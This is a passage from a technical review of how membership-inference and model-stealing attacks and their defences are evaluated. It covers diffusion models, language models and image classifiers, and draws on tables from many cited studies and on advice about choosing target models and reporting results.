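| Stable Diffusion, LAION | 45.9% | 39.4% |
| CommonCanvas-XL, MS-COCO | 88.0% | 15.6% |
| Kohaku-XL, HakuBooru | 42.0% | 30.6% |

The blind baseline beat every loss-based attack on both of the older tests. PFAMI may therefore have relied on differences between the face collections, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.917 came from 500 passes of training.

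The two Stable Diffusion tests isolate the effect of mismatched data, because they use the same model and change only the source of the non-members. PIA's AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.535 when the non-members came from LAION instead of MS-COCO. Most of its apparent success therefore came from differences between the two datasets.

The members and non-members in the new tests aren't perfectly matched either. For CommonCanvas-XL, the blind baseline flagged 88% of the members and only 16% of the non-members, although Liang and You describe the mismatch as minor because a simple comparison of image content could barely separate the two groups. Even for Kohaku-XL, where both groups came from one collection, the share flagged was 11 percentage points higher for members than for non-members, a difference too large to be chance with 2,500 images in each group. The loss-based attacks failed even with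 the help of these mismatches, so their failure is still convincing.

One pass may leave some trace that doesn't show up in the loss. Liang and You also tested attacks that train a classifier on the target's gradients, meaning the changes that training on an image would make to the weights. On Stable Diffusion with LAION non-members, the better of these attacks flagged 70.2% of the members and 27.0% of the non-members, well ahead of the blind baseline. But the non-members came from a part of LAION with translated captions, so the attack may have partly relied on differences in the captions, which an image classifier can't detect. The attacker also needs the target's weights and thousands of known members. At these rates, if one candidate in ten were a member, only about 22% of the flagged images would be members. Liang and You conclude that current attacks are not reliable evidence in copyright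 cases.

### More passes over the same images

Varying the number of passes while keeping the data fixed gives a cleaner test of their effect. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023) trained small diffusion models for between 300 and 700 epochs and attacked them using their loss at one noise level. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs, so more passes increase leakage when nothing else changes. However, the shortest run still made 300 passes, so extrapolating to a single pass would be guesswork.

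Another experiment varied the number of training images but kept the total each model saw, counting repeats, the same, so models with fewer images made more passes over them. FID in the table measures how far the generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training images | Passes | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CelebA | FID, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 500 | 0.552 | 0.635 | 13.9 |
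| 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.801 | 0.973 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 33.9 |

For the same amount of computation, fewer passes over more images gave a better generator that leaked less. The table can't separate the effect of fewer passes from that of more data. Even after five hundred passes, the CIFAR-10 model leaked little under this attack, which had an AUC of 0.552, close to what PIA achieved on Stable Diffusion after one pass.

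The attacker in these tests had the model itself. An attacker who saw only its generated images did no better than guessing when the model had trained on 6,000 or 12,000 images. When the model had trained on 600 images, the AUC was 0.931 on CIFAR-10 and 0.762 on CelebA.

In *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, Hu and Pang (2023) found the same pattern with photographs of faces. They trained models on 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 images, each for 500,000 steps. At a false-positive rate of 10%, their attack found 100% of members with 1,000 images, just over 65% with 10,000 and about 15% with 30,000.

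Their results also show that a poor choice of noise level can hide leakage. Against the model trained on 1,000 faces, the attack found every member with a false-positive rate of 0.01% at a low noise level, but guessed correctly only 52.8% of the time at a high noise level. An evaluator who tested only the high noise level might have concluded that the model was nearly safe.

### Early tests on language models

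A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss on a text is the average of −log(probability of the actual next token). As with images, a low loss is only weak evidence that the text was in the training data, because any competent model has a low loss on common phrases.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of public language models with up to 12 billion weights. The models had made about one pass over the Pile, a large collection of web pages, articles, books and computer code. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the AUC reached about 0.7. On the largest model trained on deduplicated data, an attack using the loss alone had an AUC of 0.513 across the whole Pile. Subtracting the loss of a second language model, to allow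 for how predictable each text is, raised the AUC to 0.558.

To see whether the number of epochs helped explain their results, they then attacked public models trained for different numbers of epochs on samples of C4, another collection of web text. The attacks' AUC rose roughly in proportion to the number of epochs.

Duan and colleagues also tested attacks on Pythia models throughout their single pass over the training data, always drawing the members from the latest 100 training steps. For most of the models, attacks were close to guessing at first, improved sharply within a few thousand steps, and then gradually weakened as training continued. Since the members were always equally recent, forgetting can't explain the decline. Duan and colleagues think that the models overfitted early on, when they had seen little data for their size, and generalised better later. The learning rate also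 usually falls during training, so later examples may have left smaller traces to begin with.

Other papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 on language models of this kind. Duan and colleagues suspected that this was because those papers took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. An attack can then succeed by recognising new names and events. This design is the text equivalent of comparing CelebA with FFHQ. Duan and colleagues reproduced it with Wikipedia articles, using members from before March 2020 and non-members from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of the attack with a second model rose from 0.579 to 0.796 on the same 12-billion-weight target. They could not fully recreate the earlier experiments, so they don't claim that dates explain all of the earlier results.

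Membership inference on text is also difficult because non-members often share passages with members. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the Pile. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of the loss attack on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. They don't recommend this filtering as a test, since it selects non-members that are unlike the training data.

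Conversely, an attack that looks for exact members can miss a text whose contents the model has effectively seen. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some member texts with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine non-members, the attack that uses a second model flagged only 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 4.0% of the altered scientific papers.

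### Attacking language models with LiRA

Duan and colleagues' attacks used no shadow models, so their poor results could have been due to weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* by training more than 4,000 shadow models. Their target models resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained in one pass over text from C4. They used 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that a well-known rule recommends for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. LiRA used 128 shadow models for each target size.

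| Weights in the target | Training tokens | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

A single pass therefore leaves a weak but detectable trace. Doubling the number of shadow models barely changed LiRA's AUC on the 140-million-parameter model, so putting more computation into the same attack would probably not help.

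The AUC doesn't follow model size in any simple way. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs could be partly responsible, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain a drop from 0.689 to 0.547. When they retrained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on a smaller dataset, changing only the order of the batches, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.007. The training recipe may matter more. In another experiment, a 140-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.573 after its first epoch, compared with 0.678 in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute this difference partly to very different learning rates, but they found only a modest effect when they varied the learning-rate schedule directly, so the cause remains uncertain.

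Membership inference was more successful when a model saw examples more than once. Against a 44-million-parameter model trained for one pass over the full dataset, the attack had an AUC of 0.620. When the model was instead trained for two passes over half the dataset, with the same total number of tokens, the AUC was 0.744. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the increase, because the AUC was only 0.628 after the first of those two passes. Against a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs on a fixed dataset.

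Although the AUC rose after the second epoch, LiRA found fewer members at very low false-positive rates than it had after the first. Hayes and colleagues suspect chance differences between runs, which can have a large effect when an attack finds so few members. An evaluator who reported only the AUC would conclude that the second epoch made every kind of exposure worse, while one who reported only the detection rate at low false-positive rates might conclude that it was harmless.

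When a model sees each example only once, training on less data doesn't always increase leakage. Hayes and colleagues trained models with 140 million weights on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, once each. The membership inference AUC peaked at 0.753 with around a million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes. It was probably lower at 50,000 texts because a single pass over so few texts involves too few updates for the model to learn much. An undertrained language model can therefore appear safe for the same reason as an undertrained classifier.

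### A formula for leakage and data per weight

Morris and colleagues tried to predict leakage from the size of the model and its dataset. They first measured storage capacity with random text, which a model can reproduce only by memorising it. Each example was a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained

64 · log₂(2,048) = 704 bits

As small models were trained on more and more of these strings, the total amount they memorised grew and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

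They then trained models on real web text, after removing duplicates, and attacked them using the loss alone. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate (TPR) with the positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 · PPV · TPR / (PPV + TPR)

Random guessing gives 0.5 when half of the texts are members. The formula they fitted is

F1 = ½ · [1 + 1.34 · σ(−0.034 · (r − 33.14))], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

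Here r is the size of the dataset in bits divided by the number of weights, or roughly 16 times the number of training tokens per weight. The paper prints the inverse of this ratio, but its constants reproduce its predictions only with r as defined here. The formula gives an F1 near 1 when there is little data per weight, and F1 falls towards 0.5 as the data per weight increases.

Morris and colleagues tested the formula on two larger models:

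| Weights | Training examples | Tokens per weight | Predicted F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

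The formula gets the overall decline right, though one prediction was 9 points too high. It gives 0.5 for modern language models, which train on 100 or more tokens per weight. Morris and colleagues conclude that a loss-based attack can't reliably identify an average member of such a model's training set.

That conclusion applies only to loss-based attacks. At the 20 tokens per weight that Hayes and colleagues used, the formula gives an F1 of 0.50, yet LiRA had AUCs of up to 0.70. F1 and AUC are different measures, but both equal 0.5 for guessing, so LiRA evidently used information that the formula leaves out. F1, like AUC, can fail to reflect a handful of fully exposed texts.

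The formula also does not describe training in a single pass. The small models it is based on trained for a million steps on 2,048 examples per step, so they would have gone through a dataset of 4 million examples about 500 times, and through smaller datasets more often. A larger dataset therefore meant both more data per weight and fewer passes. This probably explains why the formula predicts that leakage keeps rising as the dataset shrinks, whereas Hayes and colleagues found that leakage fell again when a model saw a very small dataset only once.

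### Repetition, timing and chance

Even in a single epoch, a model may train on the same text many times, because the dataset may contain many copies of it. If a news agency report appears on 100 websites in the dataset, the model trains on it about 100 times. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference attacks worked less well on Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

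Repetition also affects extraction, in which an attacker gives a model the start of a training text to get it to produce the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more of their training text when it had more duplicates, when the model was larger and when the prompt was longer. Extraction isn't a substitute for a membership test, though. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts they could extract and those that LiRA identified as members. In some of Morris and colleagues' tests, the membership attack had an F1 of 0.97 although extraction recovered no text.

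In Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-weight models, LiRA was more likely to identify texts seen near the end of the training pass, and it performed close to chance on texts from most of the run. Later updates had presumably erased much of what the models learned from earlier texts. Duan and colleagues also found that attacks worked noticeably better on recently seen members. An evaluator who takes all the members from the last few batches will therefore overstate the risk to the rest of the training set. The texts that LiRA identified most confidently also tended to be longer.

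As with classifiers, different training runs expose different examples. Hayes and colleagues measured this with the 127 versions of the 302-million-weight model. They calculated a flip rate for each text, which is the chance that LiRA reaches opposite decisions on two of the versions. If LiRA flags a text in a share p of the versions, then

flip rate ≈ 2p(1 − p)

The maximum is 0.5, which occurs when LiRA flags the text in half of the versions. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18.4% of the members were so evenly split that a statistical test couldn't distinguish them from coin flips. Hayes and colleagues argue that a correct decision about such a text isn't reliable evidence of membership.

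A LiRA flag still seems to be good evidence of membership even if another training run might not have produced it. Suppose LiRA flags a certain member in half of all training runs, but would flag the same text in only 2% of runs if it were a non-member. A flag is then 25 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. Almost no non-members had evenly split decisions across runs. However, a text that LiRA misses in one version of a model may still be exposed in the next.

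### Testing many documents together

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models when the attacker tests multiple documents together. They combine weak evidence from individual paragraphs into a decision about a whole document or collection.

Averaging scores over many documents can make a weak attack much stronger. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single documents, its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and the documents are independent. If an attacker averages the scores of 100 documents that are either all members or all non-members, the AUC rises to about 0.90. A publisher with thousands of articles might therefore learn whether a developer used its archive, even though the author of a single article could learn almost nothing.

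Averaging also magnifies any mismatch between the tested documents and the comparison documents. If the comparison documents are slightly newer or differ slightly in style, that difference adds up just as the trace of training does. A blind baseline therefore matters even more than it does for single examples.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

When a company fine-tunes a language model on its own records, it often reverses the conditions that limit leakage in pretraining. The dataset is small, training may repeat it several times, and the model sees it last. According to Duan and colleagues, earlier papers that reported successful attacks on language models had mostly studied fine-tuning or a different kind of pretraining, both with more than 10 epochs.

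Fine-tuning can also give the attacker a better comparison. If the company started from a public model, the attacker can download it and see how fine-tuning changed the token probabilities. *EZ-MIA*, the attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), uses this comparison and works without shadow models. It compares the two models only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Where the prediction is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability, so comparing them reveals little.

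Suppose a medical record contains the words "transferred to Leeds". The public model gives "Leeds" a probability of 1%. The fine-tuned model gives it 6% but still makes an error, because it ranks "London" first. One such increase could be chance, but if the correct token's probability rises at most of the fine-tuned model's errors in the record, the record was probably in the fine-tuning data. The attack's score is the sum of the probability increases at these errors divided by the sum of the decreases.

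*EZ-MIA* outperformed earlier attacks on most of the dataset-model combinations tested. The paper concludes that evaluations with weaker attacks may greatly underestimate how much fine-tuned models leak.

Fine-tuning does not always bring leakage back, however. Kohaku-XL, one of the image generators in CopyMark, was fine-tuned from an existing generator with a single pass over 5.2 million comic images, and all three loss-based attacks had an AUC of about 0.50. Those attacks may have been too weak to detect any leakage, but the result fits the other evidence that dataset size and the number of passes matter more than whether a developer calls the training "pretraining" or "fine-tuning".

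## How does the target's training affect comparisons of defences?

A defence against membership inference can look effective just because researchers trained the undefended model for too long. Leakage usually grows as training continues, so anything that limits training, including stopping earlier, will reduce it. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) found that early stopping worked about as well as a well-known defence. Similarly, a defence against model stealing can look effective when the stolen copy is worse only because the target is worse.

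### Early stopping as a baseline

Suppose a team trains an image classifier for 200 epochs, with and without a new defence, and attacks both versions. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, epoch 40 | 78% | 2% |
| Undefended, epoch 80 | 80% | 5% |
| Undefended, epoch 200 | 80% | 12% |
| Defended, epoch 200 | 78% | 3% |

If the team compares only the two models at epoch 200, it will report that the defence cut leakage to a quarter and lowered accuracy by two points. But a developer using no defence could have matched the defended model's accuracy, with less leakage, by stopping at epoch 40. Stopping at epoch 80 would have removed more than half of the leakage without lowering accuracy.

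To compare a defended model fairly with an undefended one, evaluators should save copies of both at regular intervals during training, attack every copy, and plot leakage against test accuracy. The defence helps at a given accuracy only if the defended model leaks less at that accuracy. The attacker's shadow models should stop training at the same epoch as the copy under attack. Otherwise, the attack may do worse on early copies only because the shadow models don't resemble them.

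The choice of epoch matters even after accuracy has levelled off. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) found that the attacker's advantage could keep rising with further epochs while test error stayed the same.

Rahmani and colleagues give the figures for a real curve, from six saved copies of one ResNet-18.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
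|---|---|---|
| 75.9% | 67.4% | 0.10% |
| 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
| 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.60% |
| 97.4% | 73.2% | 8.31% |
| 99.8% | 75.7% | 14.63% |
| 100% | 76.8% | 18.28% |

They apparently trained this network without altering the images, since its final accuracy matches that of their target without augmentation. The curve therefore gives a baseline for their augmentation results. Random flips, which had looked like a good defence, did no better than stopping early. The target trained with flips leaked 4.5% at 72.6% accuracy, and the saved copy with 72.3% accuracy leaked 4.6%. Cutout did better, roughly halving leakage at almost full accuracy. No point on the curve comes close to the result for random crops, which raised accuracy to 84.3% and reduced leakage to 0.73%.

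A new defence should therefore at least beat early stopping. It should also beat ordinary training done well, since Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues used regularisation to greatly reduce attack success at almost the same accuracy.

### Two published defences, tested again

Song and Mittal first examined adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr had proposed in 2018. The developer trains an attack classifier alongside the target and penalises the target when the classifier recognises its members:

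training loss = ordinary loss + λ · log(attack classifier's membership score)

The penalty lowers accuracy, so Song and Mittal saved the undefended model after every epoch and picked copies about as accurate as the defended models. Texas-100 in the table contains hospital records, which the model sorts by the patient's main procedure. The last two columns give the percentage of membership guesses that were correct. Random guessing would get 50%.

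| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy | Attack in the original evaluation | Song and Mittal's best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Undefended | 80.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Purchase-100 | Adversarial regularisation | 76.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase-100 | Early stopping | 76.4% | not tested | 59.2% |
| Texas-100 | Undefended | 52.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Texas-100 | Adversarial regularisation | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% |
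| Texas-100 | Early stopping | 47.9% | not tested | 59.5% |

In the original evaluation on Purchase-100, the defence appeared to lower attack accuracy by 16 points. About half of that fall came from using a weak attack on the defended model. Early stopping accounts for the rest, since it lowered attack accuracy to 59.2% with almost the same test accuracy. On Texas-100, the early-stopped model leaked slightly more than the defended one but was also 1.5 points more accurate.

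The model's accuracy figures alone show that the original attack was weak. The defended Purchase-100 model had 92.7% training accuracy and 76.6% test accuracy, so the gap attack, which only checks whether the target classifies an example correctly, is right 58.1% of the time. The original attack was right only 51.6% of the time.

The second defence, MemGuard, adds noise to the target's probabilities after training. Its designers reported an attack accuracy of 50.3% on Texas-100, while Song and Mittal measured 74.2%. The gap attack alone reaches the higher figure, because MemGuard doesn't change the predicted labels and the target's training accuracy was 48 points higher than its test accuracy.

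Song and Mittal don't compare MemGuard with early stopping, on the grounds that MemGuard doesn't reduce accuracy. But the comparison would be useful if a copy of the target from earlier in training was equally accurate and leaked less. Their results suggest this is likely. The undefended Texas-100 model in the table had the same layer sizes as MemGuard's target, the same number of training records and slightly higher test accuracy (52.3% against 51.8%). It used a different activation function, and its training accuracy was only 81%. The best attack on it was right 67.8% of the time, which was less often than for MemGuard's target with the defence applied.

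Song and Mittal also recommend adapting the attack to the defence, by training shadow models with the defence in place and tuning the attack on them. Four of the six attacks in MemGuard's original evaluation were not adapted to the defence.

### Equal accuracy and the most exposed examples

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compares five newer defences on CIFAR-10, each tuned to reach at least 88% test accuracy. Its baseline is DP-SGD rather than early stopping. DP-SGD is a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise. The amount of noise helps determine ε, which bounds how much one example can affect the outcome of training, so a smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee.

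For membership inference, the guarantee implies that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%. With an ε of 8, the right-hand side is almost 300%, so this bound rules out nothing.

Papers on new defences usually compared them with DP-SGD at an ε of about 4 to 8, which greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. None of the five original evaluations had a DP-SGD baseline above 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the new defences offer no privacy guarantee. They reduced the noise in DP-SGD until it was about as accurate as the new defences, then measured how well it protected privacy in practice. Reducing the noise raised ε into the thousands, which made the guarantee meaningless.

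Their other main change was to measure leakage for the most exposed examples. To show why, they describe a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the training set and protects everyone else perfectly. On a large enough dataset, it would pass any test that averages over people, including the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Leakage is also uneven in real models, though less extreme. Using 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, Aerni and colleagues found that LiRA identified about 4% of all members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time when it was a member.

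Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 canaries, which are examples designed to be as vulnerable to membership inference as the most vulnerable real ones. They trained 64 models per defence, each on a random half of the canaries and all of the other 49,500 training images. Using all of those images also avoids the accuracy that targets usually lose when they are trained on half of the data.

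Aerni and colleagues had to choose canaries and attacks that suited each defence. Images with random wrong labels worked as canaries for most defences. HAMP scrambles the probabilities but keeps their order, so the attacker used only labels, checking whether the target correctly classified 18 altered versions of each image. Two defences learn image features without labels, so wrong labels made no difference, and the canaries were photographs from ImageNet instead. The table shows results for standard LiRA on the ordinary images and for the adapted attacks on the canaries.

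| Defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary members found at 0.1% FPR | Canaries found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP (scrambled probabilities) | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps training loss above a set level) | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learns from models that did not see the image) | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SimCLR (features learned without labels) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
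| MoCo (features learned without labels) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD (final model sees only synthetic images) | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Among the newer defences, DFKD had the lowest leakage on ordinary images but nearly the highest on canaries. SELENA was vulnerable to near-duplicates. It trains the final model on predictions for each image from models that were not trained on that image, but a model trained on a mislabelled image can predict the same wrong label for a similar one, which passes the label on to the final model. The detection rate was 13.8% with mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% with duplicates added. For images whose duplicate was certain to be in the training set, it was 99.7%.

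At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as the best of the other defences. But when Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%, detection of canaries rose from 9.5% to 63.2%, and SELENA was then more accurate and leaked less. Comparing defences at "similar accuracy" can therefore mislead, because a difference of less than one percentage point can reverse their ranking.

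These results come from one dataset, and some of the attacks on SimCLR and MoCo needed access to the model's internal features. DP-SGD beat the other defences, but Aerni and colleagues report no result for an undefended model stopped at 88% or 91% accuracy, so it is unclear how much of DP-SGD's advantage over ordinary training a developer could get by stopping early.

### Have later evaluations followed this advice?

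Khalil and colleagues included early stopping in their 2025 comparison. On Purchase-100, it raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 89.6%, cut the attacker's advantage from 13.9 to 10.4 points and took a sixth of the training time. Mild weight decay cut the advantage further, to 7.3 points, with 89.3% accuracy. If they had compared weight decay only with the original model, it would have looked about twice as effective at reducing the advantage as it does when compared with early stopping.

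On CIFAR-10, early stopping barely changed the advantage (22.0 points instead of 22.1), because the network had already fitted 99.97% of its training images when training stopped. Stopping at the best accuracy gives only one copy of the network to compare. Song and Mittal's baseline can use an earlier copy that is only as accurate as the defended model.

Khalil and colleagues' DP-SGD baseline, however, is the kind that Aerni and colleagues criticise. It reduced the advantage on CIFAR-10 to 0.5 points, but with only 59.6% test accuracy. Setting weight decay, a standard training setting, far too high gave 59.7% accuracy and an advantage of 0.8 points, so DP-SGD was hardly better at that accuracy.

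They also propose a defence that shifts the target's outputs for unusual images towards those for typical images of the same class. It left accuracy unchanged and reduced the advantage from 22.1 to 11.9 points on the original network and from 15.4 to 7.7 on the one with weight decay and dropout. The gap attack's advantage on these networks is 12.1 and 8.1 points. The defence therefore hid most of what the probabilities revealed, but the reported figures slightly understate the remaining leakage, though by less than MemGuard's did.

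For image generators, *DIME* compares DP-SGD at ε values of 1, 4 and 10 with ordinary training, using 1,000 face photographs and 500 epochs in each case. No person appears among both the members and the non-members, which removes one unfair advantage an attack could have. With DP-SGD, all five attacks performed close to guessing, and the paper calls it a complete defence. But DP-SGD's noise slows learning, so the same number of epochs doesn't train the generators equally, and the attacks would also fail against a generator that had learned very little. A fair baseline would be an ordinary generator stopped when its images were only as good as those from the DP-SGD models.

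*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points to a second use for saved checkpoints. Its attacks score a candidate partly by how a model responds to similar examples. On undefended CIFAR-100 models, taking those responses from an early copy of the target raised one attack's true-positive rate at 0.1% FPR from 74.9% to 99.0%. Using an early copy also helped against DP-SGD. Few outsiders would have one, but a developer who saved early copies for an early-stopping baseline could use them to run a stronger audit.

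### Defences against stealing

A defence against model stealing can also appear effective because it makes the target less accurate. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies reproduce the target's correct answers more reliably than its mistakes. A less accurate target can therefore lower fidelity even if the attack works just as well. The copy's accuracy can fall too, because the attacker trains it on more wrong labels.

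*RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) combines several defences, including training the target on adversarial examples. The researchers tested this part against an attack called JBDA-TR on four image datasets, with the target returning either labels or probabilities. The copy's accuracy fell by between 0.75 and 4.05 points in seven of the eight cases and rose by 1.07 in the other. Their results table doesn't list the targets' own accuracy, and they leave out detailed fidelity results because these followed the same trend. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a less accurate target could explain falls this small.

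The attack was also weak, as its CIFAR-10 copies were only about 43% accurate even without the defence. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that attacks of this type aim to help create adversarial examples, and don't produce accurate copies. It judges defences by how much accuracy both the target and the copy lose, which at least shows the trade-off.

To tell whether a defence does more than make the target less accurate, an evaluator also needs an undefended target that is equally inaccurate. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for language models. Its defence changes how the target picks each word, favouring words that should make a copy trained on the target's answers worse. The defence estimates this effect using a stand-in for the attacker's copy. The baseline is temperature sampling, which also harms both the target and the copy, by making word choice more random. At the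 same target accuracy, copies trained on the defended answers did much worse than copies trained on the randomised ones, even though the stand-in and the real copy had different architectures.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the defence lowers the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the target's by 20% on a set of school mathematics problems. This is a much better trade-off than temperature sampling gives, so the defence does more than damage the target. A company might still not accept the loss, since its paying customers would get the worse answers too.

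Early stopping is a less predictable baseline for stealing than for membership inference. Cho and Hariharan's DenseNet teacher produced a better student after 50 epochs of training than after 200, although the teacher was less accurate at 50. If a stealing attack behaved the same way, an undefended target stopped early would be easier to copy than a fully trained one, and comparing a defence with the fully trained target would understate the defence's benefit.

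### Are overfitted targets useful as a stress test?

Researchers could defend the use of overfitted targets by arguing that a defence which hides membership in a very leaky model should cope with a less leaky one. This is reasonable when testing whether a defence fails. For example, MemGuard's target had such a large accuracy gap that even the crudest attack exposed the defence's failure. An overfitted target is also realistic for a defence meant for owners with very little data, whose models may overfit however carefully they train them.

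An overfitted target is a poor choice for estimating how much a defence would help a well-trained model, because the defence may only undo overfitting that a competent developer would have avoided. Success on an overfitted target is also weaker evidence than it seems. An overfitted model leaks a little about most of its training examples. A defence that stops this can still miss the leakage from a well-trained model, which may reveal a lot about a few unusual examples. The difference can be large, as with DFKD, where the detection rate was 1.3% on ordinary images and 72.2% on canaries.

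Canaries test defences severely without requiring a badly trained target. In Aerni and colleagues' experiments, replacing 500 ordinary training images with canaries lowered test accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, but raised LiRA's detection rate on the undefended model from 13.4% to 100%.

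## How should targets be chosen and results reported?

An evaluation should include at least one target trained about as well as its architecture allows, and should describe every target in enough detail for readers to judge how its training affected the result. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to attack benchmark models when possible, or else to train their own targets until the targets' performance is close to the architecture's best on the task. They also recommend trying any new attack on at least a few public models.

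In their August 2025 review of model stealing, Oliynyk and colleagues focus on reporting. They say a substitute's accuracy means little without the target's, and they ask papers to include both, along with fidelity. They also want authors to disclose whether they pretrained the target, the substitute or any helper model, and on which data. They recommend comparing new and old attacks on the same target, or on targets trained to about the same performance.

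Oliynyk and colleagues collected results from 34 earlier papers on stealing CIFAR-10 classifiers, and these results show why targets need to match. Their list gives no target accuracy for seven of the papers, and the targets in the rest range from 81.7% to 95.8% accuracy. Two of the attacks used only artificial images and received only labels. One made a 73.1% accurate copy of an 82.5% accurate target, and the other made a 78.7% accurate copy of a 95.5% accurate target. The second copy is more accurate, but the first came closer to its target (89% of the target's accuracy, against 82%) and used 1.6 million queries rather than 20 million. We can't tell from these figures which attack is better, because nobody knows how either would have done against the other's target.

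Two targets with equal accuracy may not be equivalent, since they can still differ in confidence and pretraining. Matching their losses and starting weights too would therefore be sensible, although Oliynyk and colleagues ask only for similar performance.

### Public models or self-trained ones?

Besides being more accurate, public benchmark models give other teams access to exactly the same weights, and nobody can suspect the evaluator of having trained the model to suit the attack.

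Public models also cover more architectures and datasets than one team could train, and testing on them has exposed problems that smaller experiments missed. Earlier work had found that a membership attack did equally well with all of a target's probabilities or with only the three largest. On SecurityNet's ImageNet models, which return 1,000 probabilities, using only the top three raised the attack's AUC by 5.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, a tool that looks for backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted). It flagged 20.9% of the public CIFAR-10 models, which were presumably clean, a much higher false alarm rate than its designers had reported on their own models.

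For membership inference, the main drawback of a public model is that the evaluator didn't control its training data. Zhang and colleagues trust models from well-known libraries to have used no extra data and to have kept the test images out of training, but they can't guarantee the same quality for models from other sources. Small errors in the membership labels matter a lot at low false-positive rates. Suppose an attack really finds 10% of members and flags 0.1% of non-members. If 1% of the supposed non-members were in fact training images, then

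measured false-positive rate = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

which is double the true rate.

Shadow models are also a difficulty, because there may be no data left to train them on and because they take a lot of compute. In their re-evaluation of LiRA, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with about seven minutes for the target alone. Most teams could not train that many copies of a large ImageNet model. Instead of using shadow models, Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker some examples that were in the target's training set.

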